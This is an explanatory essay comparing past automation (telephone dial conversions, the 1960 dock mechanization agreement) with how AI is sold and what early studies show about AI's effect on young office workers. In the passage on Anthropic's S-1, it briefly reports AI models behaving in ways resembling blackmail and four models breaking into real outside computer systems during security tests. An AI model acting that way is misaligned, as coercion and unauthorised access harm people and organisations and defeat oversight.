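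AT&T changed its mind about dial in the late 1910s. Price thinks the main reason was the steep rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, put more weight on the growth of the network. Ten telephones can be paired in 45 ways, but 1,000 in almost half a million. As a city grew, calls had to pass through more operators, so each call cost more to connect. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population was a far better predictor of whether it would switch to dial than its income or the make-up of its workforce.

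In a 1917 memorandum, the AT&T engineer Bancroft Gherardi projected that automatic equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. He later presented the change to staff as better service. Bell Telephone News (1920), a company magazine, carried an article on "machine switching" by Gherardi and a colleague. Bell Laboratories Record (1929) reports a talk in which he listed dialling among the improvements in service and said he expected more than half of Bell telephones to have it by 1934. Bell Laboratories Record (1931) promoted automatic exchanges for small towns as offering "a uniform grade of service twenty-four hours a day".

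Customers usually paid more for dial service. AT&T kept the savings on operators' wages and cited the cost of the equipment when it asked local regulators for higher rates. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Customers also took over part of the operator's job by dialling calls themselves.

### One city at a time

A telephone company spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dialling. It needed regulators' approval, new equipment, new telephones and a new directory. Engineers then made the change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboard and connecting the automatic equipment. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) found that dialling reduced the work available to them by about two-thirds.

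Much of this loss does not appear in national totals because the network was growing and many cities had not yet converted. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compared cities that converted at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, got them in March 1939.

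Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and local newspapers to work out when cities converted to dial telephones. Their main comparison covers 2,845 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had dial telephones by 1940. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held about two-thirds of operators' jobs in 1920. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The number of these young white women working as operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted.

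To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to trace. The researchers solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users link their relatives to census records. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. For every 100 operators, they found roughly the following:

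| Age at the first census | Still operators ten years later, without dial | Still operators ten years later, with dial | Reduction in the number with any paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| 21–25 | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| 26 and over | 40 | 26 | 7 |

Most operators left within ten years even without dial, often after they married. Women over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of the work, and they lost the most. About 14 in 100 of them lost jobs they would still have held ten years later, and about half that number were out of paid work. The effects on younger operators' employment are smaller and less certain.

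Operators who were still working after a conversion were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. On average, their new occupations paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities without dial. This measure uses each occupation's typical pay, so it leaves out the losses of a woman who earned less than usual for her new job or spent a year looking for it.

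A 1933 survey by Ethel Best for the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, covers some of what the census missed. Best followed up 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found other jobs, leaving 27 who had done neither. Many were unemployed for a time and then earned less. The companies had asked local businesses to help the operators find work.

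### The women who came later

Women who reached working age after their city converted to dial did much better. They were about as likely to have jobs as young women had been before the change. Out of every 100 young women in work, about 1.5 fewer were telephone operators, 0.5 more were typists or secretaries, and 0.8 more worked in restaurants. Women aged 21 to 25 often found office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. The youngest were more likely to end up in restaurant work, which paid less.

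Feigenbaum and Gross think the reinstatement effect explains most of this. With the telephone company hiring fewer young women, other employers found new work for them. A doctor, for example, might hire a "medical stenographer" to take notes. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs because rates had gone up. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that young white women were pushing other groups out of work.

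If AT&T had converted cities where jobs were already plentiful, the study would understate the harm from automation. Price's explanation, that rising wages drove the change, makes this possibility worth checking. Feigenbaum and Gross found no unusual growth in young women's employment before a conversion, so this bias is probably not serious. But their estimates are imprecise. They can only narrowly rule out a fall in young women's employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, and wages could have risen or fallen by as much as 10% without their detecting it.

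Later workers did not always find other jobs so easily. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, fewer young women had work after a conversion. Cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well.

AT&T's hiring changed even where total employment held up. It had fewer openings for beginners and needed experienced operators for the more complicated calls that remained. The share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940. Some economists now report that AI is reducing the hiring of young workers too.

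### What containers did to dock work

Before containers, dockers handled most general cargo piece by piece. They stacked crates and sacks on the dock, loaded them into slings, and packed them by hand into the ship's hold. A container is a large metal box that a manufacturer can fill at its factory. At the port, a crane lifts the whole box onto the ship, so nobody there has to touch the goods inside.

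Suppose 13 dockers load 13 tons of goods an hour by hand, or one ton per worker. A crane crew of ten later loads 20 containers an hour, each holding 10 tons of goods.

| | By hand | In containers |
|---|---|---|
| Dockers | 13 | 10 |
| Tons loaded per hour | 13 | 200 |
| Tons per docker per hour | 1 | 20 |
| Dockers needed to load 2,000 tons in ten hours | 200 | 10 |

The port would need twenty times as much cargo to give all its dockers the same hours as before. Some of the lost work moves to the factories and warehouses where people fill the containers, but dockers don't necessarily get those jobs.

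### The 1960 agreement

Container ships were still new on the Pacific coast when the dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), negotiated with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association. The union had restricted how employers could use labour. Dockers limited the size of sling loads, for example, and sometimes had to handle the same cargo more than once. In some gangs, four men rested while four worked.

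The union's leader, Harry Bridges, agreed to give up many of these restrictions in return for compensation. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could use labour-saving machinery and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The minimum gang for loading general cargo by hand was normally 13, but employers could use nine if machines stowed the cargo. Employers had to discuss crew sizes for new methods with the union. If the two sides could not agree, the employers' figure applied until the dispute was settled.

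The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an excessive workload for an individual docker, so employers could use machines to raise output but could not make each man lift more.

In return, the employers promised to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes its purpose as protecting workers "against the impact of the machines on their daily work". The fund guaranteed registered dockers and clerks pay for a minimum number of hours a week. For example, if the guarantee were 35 hours and new methods left a docker with 28, the fund would pay for the other seven. It would pay nothing if he lost those hours because trade had slumped.

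The fund also provided retirement and other benefits. The union and the employers could jointly require older men to retire early, which would leave more work for those who stayed. The men who retired were compensated, but some might have preferred to keep working.

Employers limited their risk. If the fund ran short, every benefit would be reduced in proportion. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about a full day's contribution to the fund. During most disputes, dockers had to keep working as ordered until the grievance procedure ended. They could stop over a genuine danger, but the union had to promise that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick".

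### Who was left out

The agreement covered "all present fully registered" dockers and clerks, the union's "A" men, who had first call on work. The word "present" excluded anyone who registered later. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an online encyclopedia article, explains that partly registered "B" men could not claim from the fund, although they kept their ordinary welfare and holiday benefits. Unregistered casual workers had no claim either, and they stood to lose work first because employers hired them only when registered men were unavailable.

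The fund did not directly help older port districts. Container ships need large cranes and open yards, so traffic moved from narrow piers and small harbours to ports with more space. Warehouses and cafés near the old piers lost business, but the agreement did not cover their workers.

A decade later, even registered dockers wanted better protection. In talks before a long strike in 1971, the union demanded a full week's guaranteed work or pay, no more cuts in gang size and greater control over container work. It also wanted an allowance to help men in "distressed ports" move elsewhere. The 1960 agreement had evidently not settled who would fill and empty containers, or what should happen to dockers whose port declined.

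### Why dockers got more than operators

Operators and dockers both had warning. Local newspapers reported that dial telephones were coming, and the ILWU published a 16-page explanation of the port agreement in November 1960. But the dockers had more bargaining power. Operators had formed independent unions and gone on strike before 1920, but company-run unions replaced theirs in the early 1920s, just as AT&T began to automate. The operators then had little way to demand a share of the savings, like the handloom weavers, who had no legal right to bargain collectively.

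The West Coast dockers had a single union, and a strike could idle ships from Washington State to San Diego. Employers also needed them to give up specific work rules before the new machines could save much labour. AT&T did not need similar consent from its operators.

The port fund reached many of the existing workers with the most to lose, though not the B men. A similar fund would have helped telephone operators, especially women over 25. It could have been fairly cheap for AT&T, since most operators would have left within a few years anyway.

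But Feigenbaum and Gross measured what happened to operators ten years later, while the port agreement records only what employers promised. In a letter about automation at a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) called the agreement a "landmark" and wrote that technology in ports had benefited "all sides". The agreement's terms make that doubtful for casual workers and B men.

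Both trades were also small parts of growing economies. Operators made up about 2% of employed American women in 1920, and offices and restaurants were hiring. The dockers' employers could guarantee hours partly because they expected cargo to grow and older men to retire. If employers had automated several large trades at once, displaced workers would have competed for the same vacancies. A fund with fixed contributions would have had to cut each person's benefits just as more people needed them.

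## How AI is being sold

The AT&T engineer who calculated how many operators automatic exchanges would replace later told staff that the exchanges would improve service. AI companies also make different promises to different audiences, but they make most of them in public. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI's promoters have told investors that it will take over work people are now paid to do, and told the public that it will cure diseases. They have told employers that it costs less than staff, and governments that it will determine which country leads the world.

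### Investors and employers

A software company normally competes for its customers' software budgets, which are small compared with their payrolls. In October 2024 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argued that AI companies could compete for the payrolls too, because they would sell finished work instead of tools. It described their market as services, worth trillions of dollars. Other firms had already published estimates of this size. Widder and Hicks's 2024 essay *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* lists a "$6 trillion opportunity" from the bank Morgan Stanley and gains of $2.6–4.4 trillion from the consultants McKinsey, who also sell advice on using AI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mocks such estimates with a spoof prospectus in which the upper limit of the market is global GDP.

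Sequoia had been much gloomier four months earlier, when one of its partners asked where the revenue was to justify the spending on AI. A lot of revenue has arrived since then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026.

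*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of their expenses. Optimistic investors see room to grow, since raising that share to 1% would increase Anthropic's income from these customers more than tenfold. But the customers would have to find the money somewhere, and payroll is an obvious place to cut.

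Pessimists point to Anthropic's financial commitments. Anthropic has promised suppliers of computing power minimum payments for years ahead, but many of its customers pay by usage and can cut back quickly. Estimates of its total commitments range from $637 billion to about $800 billion. Railway promoters in 1845 took a similar risk by relying on future passengers who had no obligation to travel.

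Companies often sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to employers as a cheaper kind of staff. In 2024 the start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". The same year Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, launched agents priced at $2 a conversation.

Suppose an employer pays $5 in wages for each conversation with a customer. It buys an AI agent at $2 a conversation, and a person takes over any conversation the agent can't resolve. The last column adds $1 for an employee to check each conversation.

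| Conversations the agent resolves | People only | With the agent | With the agent and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5 | $3 | $4 |
| 60% | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| 40% | $5 | $5 | $6 |

The agent saves money if it resolves more than 40% of conversations, or more than 60% if its work is checked. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) warns that sellers can exaggerate AI's productivity by ignoring the cost of checking its work.

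In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents and would increase the company's profit by $40 million that year. That is about $57,000 per agent. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant.

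### Governments and the public

OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for data centres, in January 2025, with President Trump's endorsement. They promised that it would secure American leadership in AI and create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. Sequoia had told investors three months earlier that AI would turn labour into software. Both promises could come true, because building data centres needs electricians and construction workers even if the AI they run replaces clerks. But the building jobs may last only a few years, and few clerks can move into electrical work.

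In March 2025 OpenAI argued to the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train their models on any data while copyright law restricted American developers. Like the Manchester cotton manufacturers of the 1780s, OpenAI was using the threat of foreign competition to ask for a policy that would save it money. China's AI industry is a serious competitor, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the books and pictures that AI companies use.

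*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects many of the promises made to the public, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically". That June, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of "curing terrible diseases" and finding new sources of energy, after which people would travel to the stars. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down "a form of murder".

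Free assistants have probably persuaded more people than any of these statements. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within about two months of its release, and they could judge how well it wrote a letter or explained a contract. Edison similarly let crowds into his laboratory to see the light bulb. A demonstration is better evidence than a manifesto, but users learn very little about cures or prices from a good letter.

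### The new electricity

Technology companies often compare AI with electricity. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told an audience that the generators of the Industrial Revolution had produced an "invisible valuable thing called electricity", and that data centres were now "AI factories" that produced intelligence, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Where Nvidia’s Huang Went Wrong on Thomas Edison vs. AI*. A video at the start of the event credited AI with new cures and "paving the way towards unlimited clean energy for us all". Two days later a Microsoft vice president, Saurabh Dighe, described a progression from Benjamin Franklin to Edison's light bulb to ChatGPT, and said AI had had its "light bulb moment".

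Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, thinks the comparison between AI and electricity "is not absurd, but it's too flawed to be useful". He grants that both technologies spread abilities once concentrated in a few places, have countless uses, and inspired utopian hopes and panic. But electricity provided the light and power that other tools need to work, while AI is itself a tool that needs a great deal of electricity. Norton compares electricity to the heat and water in a kitchen, and AI to better equipment.

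Norton also dislikes the phrase "AI factory", which Huang used for buildings full of chips. AI also depends on large numbers of badly paid people who label images and other data, often as isolated contractors with no way to bargain. Norton thinks these workers are the real AI factories, though they are scattered and harder to see than the workers in a cotton mill were.

In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) call AI a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, because nearly every industry handles information. They think it spreads faster because the internet is already in place. They consider writing an even better comparison. Writing let people store their thoughts outside their heads, and AI can also work on those thoughts. In one test they cite, an AI system reviewed contracts with 94% accuracy in 26 seconds, while twenty lawyers averaged 85% and took 92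 minutes.

Fang and colleagues' mathematics adds little. They model output as the product of ability, knowledge and effort, and assume that AI multiplies ability and effort by at least one. AI therefore can't reduce output in their model, even if it does so in a real office.

Norton's objection doesn't rule out the economists' version of the comparison, because a general-purpose technology need not be as basic as light or heat. Economists count computers as one, even though computers, like AI, need electricity. But Norton is right about the slogan, because it suggests that AI will become as indispensable as electricity, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

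The slogan also leaves out the unpleasant parts of electricity's history. American factories waited about forty years for their largest gains, and many people who bought shares in Samuel Insull's companies lost their money. OpenAI was just as selective about history in a January 2025 policy document, where it blamed Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 for holding back the country's car industry. The act required a man to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles on the road. Parliament wrote it for steam-driven road engines, two decades before the first petrol cars.

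In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". That is surely true of people alive today, but Altman did not say what became of the lamplighters, just as Charles Knight did not say what became of the copyists he wrote about.

### Sellers who warn about their own product

Edison warned the public that his competitor's electric current could kill, while AI companies warn about their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

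Anthropic repeated many of these warnings to investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. It also discloses that four of its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, in one case obtaining somebody's personal information.

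Some people take such warnings at face value. In early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI and had any AI to sell, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. People outside the companies give similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. A story about a break-in also seems unlikely to help a company sell software to banks.

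Others call it "doom marketing", meaning that a company advertises its product as so good that it's dangerous. Anthropic exposed itself to this criticism in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes how, days after confidentially filing to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slowing AI development, but only if its competitors around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Such an offer commits the company to nothing until the others accept. A sincere company might make the same offer, however, because slowing down alone could let a less careful competitor take the lead.

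Warnings about jobs are even harder to separate from sales talk. When Amodei says that AI could do the work of half of all junior office staff, workers hear a threat, but the same claim may also give employers a reason to buy AI. In 1835, Andrew Ure needed separate passages to address workers and employers.

The S-1 is weaker evidence for either reading than its length suggests. American law requires companies to tell investors about the main risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, noticed that Anthropic mentions that risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". This counts against the view that fear sells, since a company that believed it would have told investors more about the risk, and also against the view that Anthropic is being completely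 open.

Both readings are probably right in part. Most railway promoters of the 1840s seem to have been sincere too, but that didn't make their forecasts more accurate. A better test of how seriously a company takes its warnings is what it gives up because of them. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic won't slow down alone, and it plans to use AI to develop better AI faster because it expects to lose to competitors otherwise. It also admits in the filing that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures.

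Chakravorti makes a different complaint, that the S-1 treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic, through lawsuits, for example. A worker who loses a job to AI can't learn from it what the company expects to happen to people in the same position. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders. Chakravorti proposes that it publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for the people it affects.

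### How hype attracts money

Researchers who study hype focus more on what promoters' promises make other people do than on whether the promoters are sincere. Widder and Hicks describe how a technology can come to look inevitable. Its promoters announce that everyone will soon depend on it, and firms that fear being left behind rebuild their offices and software around it, often before it works well. Removing it then becomes expensive, so even a poor product may stay. IBM followed this strategy with its early computers, refitting customers' offices to suit its machines, and customers came to feel safe buying from IBM because everyone else did.

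Investment can work in the same way. An investor who doubts that AGI is near may still buy shares if other investors believe in it. Their money pays for data centres, which produce better models, which seem to confirm the belief. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI lends itself to this better than most inventions because nobody agrees on what it is. A new insulin has failed if it doesn't control blood sugar as its maker promised, but a company that promises AGI can change the definition or the date. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI for their own purposes as AI that earns at least $100 billion in profits.

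Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype rises around a particular product and fades when it disappoints. Deep hype is about transforming civilisation at some uncertain future time, so it is hard to show now that a promise has failed, and the hype can keep attracting money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves includes warnings of extinction because they also make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and its developers seem like its natural guardians.

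This is a good description of how vague promises work, but if utopian promises and terrible warnings are both hype, it's hard to think of anything an AI company could say about the distant future that wouldn't be. Belsunces Gonçalves also bases the argument on selected statements and doesn't measure whether they influenced investment. Campbell and colleagues did test this for the Railway Mania and found no such effect from week to week. Some AI forecasts also have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, which people will soon be able to check.

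Promoters can also be vague with single words. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points to terms such as "agent", "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. For example, the researchers who popularised "chain-of-thought" methods had a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the model was really reasoning, but put "Elicits Reasoning" in their paper's title. Readers may take away the everyday meaning, while the researchers can fall back on the technical one if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and don't think it requires intent to deceive.

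For an employer who pays for an AI "agent," the label matters less than how often the product finishes the job, which researchers can measure.

### What AI companies promised and what they delivered

In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents might join the workforce that year and change how much companies produced. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so the prediction looked badly inflated. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

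In 2024, Widder and Hicks wrote that the AI bubble was slowly deflating and that language models often failed to automate the work that chief executives claimed they could. People who dismissed agents in late 2025 were right about the products available then, but they failed to anticipate how much more capable agents would become in the following year. Even so, a firm that had sacked its freelancers in January 2025 because of Altman's prediction would have been in trouble for most of the time since, and even the new model falls short on nearly three projects in five.

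OpenAI promised in 2023 that AGI would help to discover new scientific knowledge. AI has already done so in mathematics, whether or not the systems involved are called AGI. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September 2026, and the company's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, in October. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November. These results are tangible progress, although Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that deep hype often continued "without delivering" it.

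A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so AI agents can try many approaches and quickly find out which ones work. Success with proofs doesn't mean the promised cures are equally close, because a new drug has to go through years of trials in patients, however quickly AI designs it.

Ordinary office work lies in between. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Such a gap could arise if, for example, a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and the rest on planning, testing and review. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours instead of 36. The release then takes 77 hours, so the same team can produce about 30% more releases. A seller could honestly advertise either the 180% or the 30%, and most would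 choose the 180%.

Some sellers misrepresented what they had. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, with fraud. They said its AI completed effectively none of the purchases and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made them by hand.

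These companies were all small, and each case concerned what a product could do at the time. Regulators can test whether an app buys shoes by itself, but not whether AI will one day make most goods cheap, so the largest promises are the least exposed to this kind of enforcement.

### Whether the public believes it

Americans were mostly unconvinced in 2025. In April of that year the Pew Research Center compared a survey of the public with one of AI experts. It asked what effect AI would have over the next twenty years:

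| Share expecting a positive effect on | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| The United States overall | 17% | 56% |

People were more willing to believe that AI would improve medicine than that it would bring general prosperity, and 64% of the public expected it to lead to fewer jobs. In a later Pew survey that year, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

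Opinion of AI differs widely between countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than China's population, so the true gap may be smaller.

AI experts know far more about the technology than the American public does, but many of them also earn their living from it. A person can believe every claim about what AI will be able to do and still doubt that the benefits will reach people like them, so the difference between the two groups' views doesn't show that the public is badly informed.

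## Who is bearing the costs of AI so far

The case that AI has already harmed people is strongest for graduates looking for a first office job, households that share a power grid with data centres, and writers and artists whose work was used to train the models. Investors may suffer much larger losses later. Researchers have found no large loss of jobs among American or Danish workers as a whole, though their methods could have missed a moderate one.

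### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, a measure based on how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compare the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

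Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Many articles still quote 13% or 16% from earlier versions of this study. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes in each firm's total hiring. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over about the next year.

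The employment gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and less because employers dismissed them. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Workers who already had jobs have so far lost little, whereas telephone operators over 25 lost the most when their cities switched to dial.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI is a cause of the gap, which kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it for help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

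But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and in one version of the comparison, which ran to April 2026, allowing for education cut the gap from 19% to 10%. Something else may have been hurting graduates, or AI may hurt graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The ADP sample contains few small firms and no new ones, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

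Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that similar relative declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. They also report that Tucker, of the Census Bureau, found a 12.4% decline for ages 22–24 in government records and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Most of the decline would then be due to AI or something else.

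### Why other studies find nothing

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said the tools saved them time. But after two years, neither earnings nor recorded hours had changed, and the study could rule out effects larger than 2%. The result also held for early-career jobs.

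The Danish study is the best evidence on what happens to people who use AI at work, but it is weaker evidence on people who were never hired. If employers everywhere took on fewer beginners because of what they expected AI to do, firms that had adopted chatbots would look no different from firms that hadn't. Meng and Chen report that Denmark has seen a decline too, but that it is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage the use of chatbots. This suggests that either employers' expectations of AI are causing the decline or AI isn't the cause.

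American studies of graduates also seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The finding held when Fairlie and Wu checked whether discouraged graduates had stopped looking for work.

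Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is still employed, so the loss appears in earnings figures but not in the unemployment rate. The Census Bureau's estimate is also for the most exposed subjects, and it would be smaller if they were averaged with nursing and teaching.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not what weakened the labour market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. That is persuasive about the general weakness, but it doesn't explain why exposed jobs did worse among people of the same age.

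Industry totals are even less sensitive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, examined how many jobs American workplaces created and destroyed up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no link with exposure to language models. They acknowledge that a slow effect would produce the same result as no effect. Job losses confined to one age group are even harder to detect in these totals. If people aged 22–25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an industry and their number falls by 19%, total employment falls by only 1.9%, which ordinary growth can easily hide.

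Meng and Chen worked out how much job loss such results could miss. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and said it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. An hour of AI use therefore saved about 22 minutes, or 0.36 of an hour. If employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, an occupation would lose about 0.36% of its jobs for each 1% of its working hours spent using AI.

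Meng and Chen then repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, that had found no clear effect. They could not rule out a loss of up to 0.39%. Researchers can therefore report "no effect" even if somebody has lost an hour of work for every hour AI saved. In an American workforce of about 160 million, that loss would equal between 2 and 3.5 million jobs. Nobody has shown that this many jobs have been lost, and the calculation assumes, among other things, that all occupations respond to AI in the same way. But the possibility is a good reason not to treat the null results as reassurance.

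### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a new organisation called RAISE US estimated how many people had not been hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend.

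White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the 1.5 million is growth that didn't happen, and the size of that part depends entirely on the trend line. The decline also began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. RAISE US, whose backers include AI companies (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026), aims to prepare workers for an AI economy, so it has some interest in the problem being large, though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

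Job advertisements are the least reliable evidence. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July and 29% in September. A figure that moves 11 points in two months is weak evidence of a lasting change in the demand for labour. Employers have also been posting more advertisements per hire for six years.

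The studies disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, find a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations and no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll records, find changes in employment but hardly any in base pay. The Apollo result depends heavily on low-paid service workers, for whom the paper reports a 24.3% decline. Their pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway, and the payroll records therefore deserve more weight.

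### Electricity, water and the November ballots

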